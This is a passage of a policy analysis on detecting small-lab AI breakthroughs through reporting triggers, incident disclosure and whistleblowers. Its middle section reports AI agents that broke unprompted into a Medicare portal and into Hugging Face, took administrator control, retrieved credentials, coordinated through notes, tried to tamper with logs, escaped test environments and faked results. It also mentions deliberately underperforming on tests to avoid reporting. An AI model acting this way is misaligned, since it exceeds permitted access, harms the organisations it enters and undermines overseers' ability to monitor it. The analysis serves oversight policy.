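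A similar rule for AI methods would formally cover the ten-person laboratory. It would be much harder to apply, because an engineer who finds a software flaw recognizes it at once, while someone who discovers a learning algorithm may not know there is anything to report. The Chinese rule also depends on a product whose provider the ministry can identify. An unknown laboratory with nothing to sell could ignore a reporting rule and would probably go undetected for a while.

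### The case for compute thresholds

Compute has advantages as a reporting trigger. In its guidelines, the Commission calls it "straightforward for providers to estimate", as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. A developer can estimate it before training, using the same short multiplication used to check DeepSeek's figures for V3. At the chip speed and price assumed for the laboratory, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million and 10²⁶ about $170 million. A developer that spends this much does so deliberately and has lawyers who can advise it on reporting.

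The thresholds also fit most of what is known about AI progress. If nearly all large gains so far have depended on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and if the biggest spenders reach each new capability first, as Heim and Pilz argue, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will usually cover the most capable models. Doctoral students would not have to file reports. A breakthrough that needs little compute would be a rare exception, and a legislature might reasonably decide not to burden thousands of people because of it.

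Lowering the threshold would be a poor way to catch that case. The Commission's working paper used 10²² FLOP, exactly the laboratory's figure, as its sign of a general-purpose model, and the final guidelines raised this to 10²³, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A reporting duty at 10²² would be unmanageable. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips spent all year on 10²² FLOP training runs, at the speed of DeepSeek's chips, they would complete about 210,000 runs, and an office that received a report on each would have to read more than 500 a day. The discoverer could still avoid the duty by improving the method until it needed half as much compute.

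Even without a breakthrough, a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, the rate at which Fist said costs were falling, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²² in under seven years. The laws will then cover the newest models at the largest companies, while many small groups train systems as good as today's best without being covered. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous today's best systems are.

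### A capability trigger

Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever a model passes a certain level of ability, however little compute it took. The European definition already works this way for models on the market. A version for the laboratory would have to cover internal use and set no minimum size. It might require anyone whose model outperforms every commercially available model on most parts of a standard set of tests to notify a named office within 72 hours.

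This would spare most small developers, since very few of them have a model that beats everything on sale. It would also stay up to date, because the level to beat would rise with each new commercial release. The words "most parts" exclude specialised models. The small model in *DeepSeekMath* beat much larger open models at mathematics, and an office that had to investigate every such result would have little time for other work.

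But the developer controls the tests, and could avoid reporting by not running them or by training the model to do badly on them. A law could apply to anyone who has good reason to believe that the model would pass, but a prosecutor would then have to show what the developer believed. The test questions would have to be secret or change often, because a model trained on them could set off a false alarm.

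The trigger also comes late, because it applies only once the system works, and by then the discoverer may have had the method for months. In Byrnes's fastest scenario, a single training run goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within a week, and 72 hours is nearly half of that. A capability trigger would be more useful if progress took a year or two, but then a government would also have other chances to notice.

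### Notice of large efficiency gains

An earlier warning might come from a duty to report unusually efficient training. The law could use the compute-equivalent gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured,

G = C_ref / C_new,

where C_new is the compute that the new method used and C_ref is the compute that known methods need for the same performance. If the best commercial model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the laboratory's G is at least 10,000. Fist's cost estimate for V3 would give DeepSeek a G of roughly 10.

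DeepSeek would therefore have fallen below a hundredfold threshold, measured against models of the same date, and the laboratory would have exceeded it by a wide margin. Josephson measured only small gains for advances that work at any scale, which suggests that this threshold would seldom cause a false alarm. A tenfold threshold would be more sensitive but also more arbitrary. Gundlach and colleagues measured two gains for the Transformer, one below tenfold and one above, so whether its inventors had to report would have depended on which level of performance they had tested.

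A small team can't calculate G without C_ref, and companies such as OpenAI no longer disclose how much compute their models take. A government could solve this by publishing a reference curve, a graph of how much compute known methods need for each score on a standard test. The Commission is well placed to draw one, because companies that notify it of a systemic-risk model must supply a compute estimate and explain their method. The curve could combine data from many models to avoid exposing any one company's figures.

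C_new should include the compute that went into any larger model whose output the new one learned from, so that distillation counts against the developer. For a different reason, New York's original RAISE text also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million (New York State Senate). The rewrite dropped this provision.

The trigger would miss compute-dependent methods at first, because their G would be low in small experiments. This matters less for a breakthrough that is compute-cheap in the strict sense. But an early version of the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects might only play toy games, in which case it would have no score on a language test and could not be placed on the curve.

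### Reports on automated AI research

A third proposal is to make developers report when AI systems do a large share of their AI research, because a laboratory whose system can improve its own methods may find several breakthroughs in quick succession with hardly any people involved. The quarterly summaries in the state laws partly address this, since they cover risks from internal use, but developers don't have to report how much research the models do.

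Such a rule would be hard to word. The share could mean lines of code, hours of work or decisions about which experiment to run, and a company might report 90% on one measure and 10% on another. A government could more easily ask for particular facts, such as how many experiments the company ran last quarter that no employee designed, and whether any changed how it trains its models. Inspectors could check the answers against the company's logs.

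Officials could use these reports from large developers to judge when to expect discoveries to come faster. The ten-person laboratory would be the most interesting source, because it has an exceptional system and uses it for research. But it would report only if the duty had no size threshold, and a rule for everyone who lets an AI system run experiments would by now cover a large part of the field. Combining the duty with the capability trigger would work better. Once the laboratory had notified the office that its model beat the commercial ones, the office could ask how the laboratory was using it.

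New York could try some of this without a new statute. The act lets its new office consider further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. From January 2027 the office could try a rule asking frontier developers to report their efficiency gains or their use of AI in research, including work on small models. A company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act. The office can't extend the duties to the laboratory, because the legislature has fixed the threshold at 10²⁶.

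### How the ten people would know

The laboratory can work out from its chip bill that none of the existing laws applies. Any duty that did cover it would have to be nearly as easy to recognise, and California has made this an official consideration. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will cover them, how complicated it is to decide, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, and on the third if the compute is rented. A capability threshold does badly on the first, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained.

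Lawmakers could make up for this by tying the duty to report to something almost every team already does, which is to compare its model with the best commercial ones. If the organisations that run the standard tests showed a short notice next to any record score, with the office's address and the deadline, the ten people would learn of their duty when it began. Lawmakers could reuse the New York act's wording, so that the 72 hours would start when the team had facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that its model was ahead. A team that ran the tests privately on its own machines would not see the notice, but it could hardly claim not to know its score.

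Teams would still need a reason to comply. New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large developers, and fines of that size would not deter a laboratory that expected to earn $1 billion from its method. For a small team, the other legal consequences of silence might matter more than the fine. If reporting were required, officials could investigate a failure to report as an offence, and an employee who disagreed with the secrecy could report it as a violation. The employee would also need protection from being fired, which a later section discusses.

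## AI agents' break-ins of 2026: how long governments waited to be told

Even if a laboratory doesn't report a breakthrough, others may find out about it if the laboratory's AI system interferes with their computers. In 2026, AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, broke without instruction into several organisations' systems while their developers were training or testing them. The dates of these incidents show how quickly governments learn of an effect that the developer did not intend and may not have noticed at first.

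### The Medicare portal

On 18 June OpenAI was running an experimental model that it never meant to release, without the full safeguards on its products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it got into the non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. It ran commands there and read internal files, still looking for the number. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model read anyone's medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account.

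OpenAI's staff did not notice the Medicare incident for weeks. They found it by searching old runs after the Hugging Face attack in July, and had documented it by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next, using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff check that inbox once a day and saw the message a day and a half later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the press conference on 24 September at which Prime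 Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the break-in. For the first 55 days the company did not know what its model had done, and it then knew for 29 days before telling Australia. The email was an indication, but recognition came only on day 89, when the agency confirmed the weakness, or on day 93 if recognition means that someone who could direct a national response knew.

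OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If so, the investigation missed the model's access to credentials. OpenAI's security team wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of such access, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as Gibson reproduces it, lists credentials among the things retrieved. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known of the break-in for about three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

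OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The week before the hearing, OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports. OpenAI could therefore probably have avoided most of the 29-day wait.

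The review also found that OpenAI's agents had visited three other Australian sites. Marles said those visits seemed entirely normal and had involved only public information. OpenAI, however, said its agents had used an exposed access key at a Victorian health agency, and it could not tell whether the agency meant outsiders to see the data. It also said agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age, the agent made an unsuccessful attempt there before it turned to the Medicare portal. The institute's logs may therefore have held a sign of trouble before the break-in, but there is no report that anyone saw it.

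### Hugging Face

OpenAI had much earlier signs of the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share models and code. OpenAI's technical report on the attack traces those signs back to the spring. The company ran its agents on sealed-off machines that could get software packages through an internal service. In May, agents began leaving one another notes on that service, and on about 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders linked it to a test of hacking skill, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.

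By the next day agents were on the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently looking for material to help them pass the test. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the notes' significance. The company had the evidence for weeks without recognising it, much as governments did with DeepSeek's papers.

Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it within two days, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected agents misbehaving inside the company's network. The next day OpenAI staff asked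 Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found. OpenAI realised it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk by two OpenAI staff. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

An official who read Hugging Face's announcement would have learned of the attack five days after it began, and could have learned who was behind it five days after that. It is unclear when Hugging Face or OpenAI first told a government directly. No outside account appeared until 26 August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI's premises. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a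 summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also tried to tamper with logs.

### What made the delays long or short

The record for other companies is less complete. Anthropic found that its models had got into three organisations during tests, and Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. AFP gives no dates for either. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's misconfigured tests back to April and dates the company's disclosure to 30 July. The figures in brackets in the table count days from the start of the incident.

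| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August (55 days) | 10 September (84 days) | 24 September (98 days) |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July (9 days) | Unknown | 16 July by the victim (5 days); 21 July by OpenAI (10 days) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July (3 to 4 months) |
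| Later New South Wales hack (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

The two OpenAI cases with full dates differ mainly in the victim. Hugging Face is a technology company that was watching its own systems, and it announced the attack before OpenAI knew of any connection. The Medicare portal was an old system holding non-sensitive statistics, and Services Australia seems to have learned of the break-in only from the email. Its staff then had to search their logs to check that the model had done no more than OpenAI said.

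OpenAI was able to find the June Medicare break-in because it had logs, but it began its review of billions of past training and evaluation runs only because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had picked a less watchful victim in July, OpenAI might not have found the Medicare break-in until much later.

The break-in violated no Australian law then in force, according to Head Topics, so nobody was under legal pressure to report it quickly. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. They include compulsory incident reporting and possible criminal liability for failing to prevent harm, according to Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns*. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties, but the government had not yet announced the deadline. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have shortened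 the 84-day wait by at most 26 days, because OpenAI did not know about the break-in for the first 55.

No journalist seems to have been the first to tell a government about any of these break-ins, but officials did worry about the press. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff read that OpenAI was about to publish other incidents and asked whether Medicare would be among them. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree to say nothing in public without the agency's consent. Other ministers' offices heard the next day, though the emails don't prove that this was because officials feared a news story. The detailed timeline became public on 23 November only because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents.

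These delays probably understate how long such incidents stay hidden, because nobody can measure the delay for a break-in that hasn't been found yet. At the time of the hearing, OpenAI was still reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025. If the review finds a break-in from that month, the delay will be at least ten months. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents that defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically.

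### The state as its own tester

A government that runs its own tests can learn of an attack without waiting for a company's email. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models, and Australia's planned regulator would also evaluate models independently. If a model attacks something it shouldn't during such a test, a state employee can see it the same day. Services Australia spent most of a week finding the email and checking that the weakness was real. A state tester would already have the logs and could skip most of that work.

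The tester would still have to convince someone with the power to act. In the Medicare case, officials rated the incident "low" in impact, which was fair given the data involved, and four more days passed between confirmation and the call to the prime minister's office. Officials might pass on a more serious finding sooner, but they might not recognize a subtle finding about what a model could do as worth reporting.

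Getting access to the right model is harder. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran mainly on a prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company did not plan to release. The Medicare model was also internal. A programme that tests finished products would probably not have tested either model.

State testers could still be useful after an attack by an unknown system. Testers who have watched all the leading models try to break into practice networks have a fair idea of what those models can do. When a hospital or a ministry reports a strange intrusion, they can judge better than most people whether a known model could have carried it out.

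### What a break-in would show of a new method

If the ten-person laboratory's system broke into a university's computers, the university's logs might show thousands of commands, stolen passwords and a speed no human attacker could match. Specialists could conclude that an AI agent was responsible and estimate how skilled it was. They could not work out how much compute its training had taken, because a command looks the same whether the system behind it cost $17,000 or $170 million.

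Hugging Face had traces of its attackers but could not identify the company behind them. Everything the public knows about the prototype's training came from OpenAI, which disclosed that the prototype was about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol model and that the training aimed at persistence and cooperation between agents. A government that wanted to know whether an unknown attacker had used a new method would likewise need to find the developer and get an answer.

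Investigators would naturally suspect the well-known companies first. They could ask each to search its records, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites. Suppose investigators start out thinking that there is an 80% chance that a known company's agent was responsible, a 19% chance that a criminal or a foreign state was using a known kind of model, and a 1% chance that the attacker was something new. If the companies' searches would find a real incident 90% of the time and all come back empty, the chance of something new rises to

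0.01 / (0.08 + 0.19 + 0.01) ≈ 3.6%.

That is too low to conclude that there has been a breakthrough. But if state testers also judged the intrusion 20 times as likely to come from a new kind of system as from a known one, the chance would rise to about 43%, enough to justify a serious search. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a government would need people who know the limits of existing models.

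A breakthrough may well involve no break-in for governments to investigate. OpenAI's billions of runs included only a few known break-ins, which suggests that very few runs lead to one. If one run in 100 million led to a break-in, a small laboratory that did 100,000 runs would have a 0.1% chance of causing at least one. A laboratory could also keep its system off the internet, or use it only on mathematics and its own code. A system learning toy games, as an early version of Byrnes's might, would be unlikely to need access to anyone else's computer.

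A small laboratory might also be careless. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant to supply them with ordinary software, and a laboratory of ten people could easily leave a larger security gap. A much more capable system might find a way out far more often than OpenAI's models did. In that case, a government might hear of the system within days if the victim was as alert as Hugging Face.

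A government would then need the laboratory's records, which may be incomplete. OpenAI could reconstruct events in May and June because it had kept its logs and had responders, outside investigators and its own models to search them. A laboratory of ten researchers may delete data from old runs to free up disk space and have nobody on call at night. If its system also tampered with its logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do, the researchers might truthfully tell an investigator that they did not know whether the system was responsible.

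## Insiders who tell: Soviet defectors and AI whistleblowers

If a laboratory deletes its logs, its staff still know what they found. Scher ranked whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most likely ways to expose a covert project. The Soviet biological weapons programme partly supports this view, because Western governments learned its real size from two of its scientists. But the programme began in about 1928, and the first of the two defected only in 1989, after tens of thousands of people had worked in it.

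### Biopreparat

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), it was already breaking the main provisions and was about to expand its germ weapons programme. Much of the new research went to Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to be developing medicines and civilian biotechnology.

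Christopher Davis, who worked on the programme for British defence intelligence, estimates in *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) that Biopreparat had 50,000 or more staff at its height, across 52 sites, and that perhaps another 15,000 people worked in the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories. Some of the sites were only workshops or garages, so by no means all of these people were scientists. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. But a fermenter, like a server with eight chips, looks the same whatever its owner uses it for, and analysts could not tell from a satellite photograph whether a Biopreparat plant made vaccines or plague.

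Most Biopreparat employees were told that their institute did civilian research, and some were told that it worked on defences against germ attack. Only people with a special "F" clearance officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. Others certainly guessed, and Zilinskas writes that Biopreparat's scientists learned a good deal from military colleagues who talked at work or while relaxing. But people elsewhere in the Soviet system seem to have known nothing. American researchers interviewed former Soviet strategic planners between 1990 and 1993, and the two volumes that resulted do not contain the word "biological".

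Western governments had also stopped looking hard. The United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969, and Davis recalls that intelligence desks then closed, budgets shrank and the specialists retired or moved to other jobs. Many officials came to believe, wrongly, that the Americans had abandoned the weapons because they didn't work. Governments could likewise stop watching a line of AI research that the big companies have dropped, because they assume it doesn't work.

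### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the case through declassified American documents. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first brief report that October, and early in 1980 it reported that an explosion at a secret military site had killed about a thousand people. American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and a visit by the defence minister. This evidence had been in their files for months, but they had no reason to look for it before the reports.

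The intelligence agencies then moved fairly fast. In March 1980, eleven months after the outbreak, a committee of analysts found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records one partial dissent, from the department itself. The department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence was too weak to show that the site was still producing them.

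The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American analysts rejected this explanation almost at once, but some respected outsiders did not. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to review its evidence, which did not convince him. Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. American agencies had also accused the Soviets' allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that did not hold up. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States and called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

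He later helped to prove himself wrong. He took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and returned in 1993, by which time Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted the truth. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Animals had died further along the same line. According to Wampler and Blanton, the cause was a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace.

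The early rumours were therefore wrong about the explosion and the thousand dead, but right about the main point. Someone who dismisses a report because its details are wrong may miss that its central claim is true. Although the agencies were right about Sverdlovsk, they had learned about only one site. The Reagan administration spent years accusing the Soviets of running a large illegal programme, but even these accusations understated it.

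### What Pasechnik changed

On a visit to France in 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Davis (2014) told Congress that Pasechnik reached Britain in October. Zilinskas puts his arrival in March, but Davis helped debrief him and is probably the more reliable source.

In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis describes reading the first short message about what Pasechnik had to say. His heart sank, because he could tell from that one piece of paper that at least part of the programme was strategic, meaning designed to kill large civilian populations and decide a war. Davis says analysts already had "quite a lot of the bones" and, by the middle or late 1980s, firmly believed that a substantial secret programme existed. But they had to argue for it against sceptical academics,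 and they lacked the details that would have convinced a minister. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the effort Pasechnik described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

The two governments acted quickly compared with the other cases. By April 1990 the American president and the British prime minister had authorised a formal protest in Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four sites. The hosts had cleaned the laboratories and prepared cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the inspectors found a steel test chamber whose light supposedly didn't work. When a colleague passed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and would not let go. The inside of the door was badly dented, and the hosts said workmen had hammered it to make it fit. Without Pasechnik, the inspectors would hardly have known to ask about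 explosions, and the dents would have meant little to them.

A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, arrived in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and could describe the whole organisation, whereas Pasechnik had run only one part of it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* also dates outsiders' knowledge of the programme's full size to these two defections. Pasechnik's name did not appear in the British press until January 1993, more than three years after he defected, when The Spectator (1993) interviewed him.

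### Many knew and few could tell

Biopreparat had existed for sixteen years, counting from 1973, before an insider gave the West a full account. Even including a few other defectors who have never been named, the insiders who told were a tiny fraction of a workforce of 65,000.

The risk explains much of this. A Soviet scientist who told a foreign government committed treason, which could carry the death penalty, and few could travel abroad to do it. Telling anyone at home was also pointless, because the leadership had ordered the work. Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, later said the official account he received at the time blamed a dog. After becoming president, he complained that his own experts had done all they could to keep the truth from him.

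Loyalty mattered as well. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this crude, but others may well have believed it. An AI company founder who tells staff, sometimes correctly, that a less careful rival is six months behind gives them a similar reason to keep quiet.

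Pasechnik and Alibek, the two best-known sources, were both senior. A technician could have described only a small part of the program, but they knew enough to be believed, and Pasechnik at least was trusted to travel abroad. In an AI team of four, everyone may know as much about the method as Pasechnik knew about his institute. A small team therefore has few potential informants, but each could tell a government nearly everything about the method.

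An engineer at a Chinese start-up who wanted to warn Washington would be in much the same position as Pasechnik, needing a way to make contact, someone to check the story and a safe place to live. American whistleblower law would not help them. An engineer in California has a much easier choice, at least in theory, because nobody there goes to prison for calling a federal official about a danger. The main deterrents for American employees are contracts, money and friendship.

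### The 2024 dispute at OpenAI

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. Sam Altman said the clause embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise.

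In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar employees from criticizing them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked for protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. Its central complaint was that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers the signatories worried about broke no law. A breakthrough might break no law either, so whistleblower law might not protect an employee who reported it.

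The next month the press reported a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. The unnamed complainants alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. The SEC is not known to have taken any action. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the suppression of whistleblowers as one example of leading AI companies lowering their standards.

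These disputes show how a company can make people's savings depend on their silence without openly threatening anyone, though none of the disputes was about a secret method.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 has reporting duties that don't cover the ten-person laboratory, but it protects some employees who speak up. New York's general labour law has an older and broader rule. In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and this protection is due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission's AI Office opened an online channel through which anyone with a professional connection to an AI provider can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials.

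U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It does not appear to have become law.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they must reasonably believe | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees of a developer above 10²⁶ FLOP whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in such a job who can investigate |
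| New York labour law | Current and former employees of any private employer | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU directive and AI Act | Staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act, actual or likely | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in limited cases |
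| Federal bill (not in force) | Employees and contractors of AI developers | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let a foreign entity get the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a supervisor |

Suppose an engineer at the ten-person laboratory writes to a government office in March, saying only that her team has a method that needs a ten-thousandth of the usual compute. The discovery she describes is lawful, and no rule in the table clearly protects her. Her employer could dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

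The method is a trade secret, so she could also be liable for revealing it. Since 2016, American federal law has given people immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She suspects no violation, so the immunity would not cover her.

In June she writes again to say that the system can now give step-by-step help with making a pathogen and that the founders intend to publish it next week. This is a specific danger to public health, so the labour law would probably protect her if the laboratory is in New York, although it generally expects her to tell her employer first unless the danger is imminent. The federal bill would also protect her, if Congress passed it, because the founders know of the danger and are ignoring it. SB 53 still would not, because the laboratory is far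 below its compute threshold. Even at a large company, she might not count as a covered employee, since her job is to improve the algorithm.

Under European law, there is no breach to report while the laboratory keeps its system to itself. Once it prepares to sell access in Europe without notifying the Commission, a breach is likely, and the directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur as well as those that have happened. It also protects people who turn out to be mistaken, if they had reasonable grounds for what they reported.

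She can therefore speak safely only when the danger is "specific" and "substantial." A general fear that a powerful, low-compute method will end badly is probably not specific enough. By the time she can name a particular danger, the method may have been working for months, and the government will have lost the early warning that made her valuable. Lawmakers have good reason for this restriction, since a law that protected any employee who passed on any impressive result would let people hand over a competitor's secrets in the name of safety.

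If even small teams had a legal duty to report large efficiency gains, ordinary whistleblower law would cover an employee who disclosed an unreported one. Without such a duty, a legislature could protect employees who confidentially report gains above a fixed size to one named office, and forbid that office to pass the method on. Employees would still have no right to tell a newspaper or a rival.

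### What stops people in a small team

Legal protection against dismissal helps a whistleblower less in a team of ten than in a company of thousands. If an official arrives with well-informed questions, the founders can infer that one of eight or nine colleagues has talked, and the questions may narrow it to two. A court can order the company to give the whistleblower her job back, but it can hardly make her former friends work with her. A start-up may also have no money to pay damages if its investors leave.

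Her shares are a bigger obstacle. If she owns 2% of a laboratory that expects to earn $1 billion from its method, her stake is worth $20 million to her. If she sees a 50% chance that the founders will identify her and find a way to cancel it, her expected loss from reporting is $10 million. OpenAI's old exit agreement also threatened people's equity, and that clause seems to have been effective without the company ever using it.

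Large companies can limit what each employee knows. Vector was able to employ 4,200 people while telling only 30 of them the full story, and OpenAI restricted knowledge of its encryption research in 2026 to staff who needed it. An engineer who sees only one component of a new system may not know there is anything to report. AI agents could shrink the informed group further, and a company could use AI to search its staff's messages for signs that someone is about to talk. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They were considering projects that use thousands of chips. A project with ten chips needs fewer accomplices, and its leaders can choose them more carefully.

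The engineer may also reasonably expect officials not to believe her. Companies have announced so many revolutions in AI that another will not impress officials. Newspapers reported widely on Q* in 2023, but the reports probably led no official to act. A company could even encourage false rumours to discredit a future whistleblower. Like the early Sverdlovsk reports, her account would probably contain errors. She might be right about the amount of compute but exaggerate what the system can do, and an expert who spotted the exaggeration might dismiss the rest.

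### Channels, rewards and people able to judge

Anonymous channels partly protect an informant. The AI Office's tool lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering, and in the United States an informant can go to the SEC through a lawyer without giving a name. But if she works on a tiny team, the contents of her message identify her almost as well as a signature would. Officials could protect her better by hiding the reason for their visit. If an office already visited 200 research groups a year because they had stopped publishing, it could add hers to the next month's list, and the founders would have no particular reason to suspect a tip. This works only if the visits are routine before the first informant writes.

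Authorities would also need to respond to a report quickly. Under the EU directive, an authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Those limits suit an inquiry into falsified financial accounts, but they may be too long for an AI breakthrough, since three months is an eighth of the two years that Byrnes allows for his whole progression.

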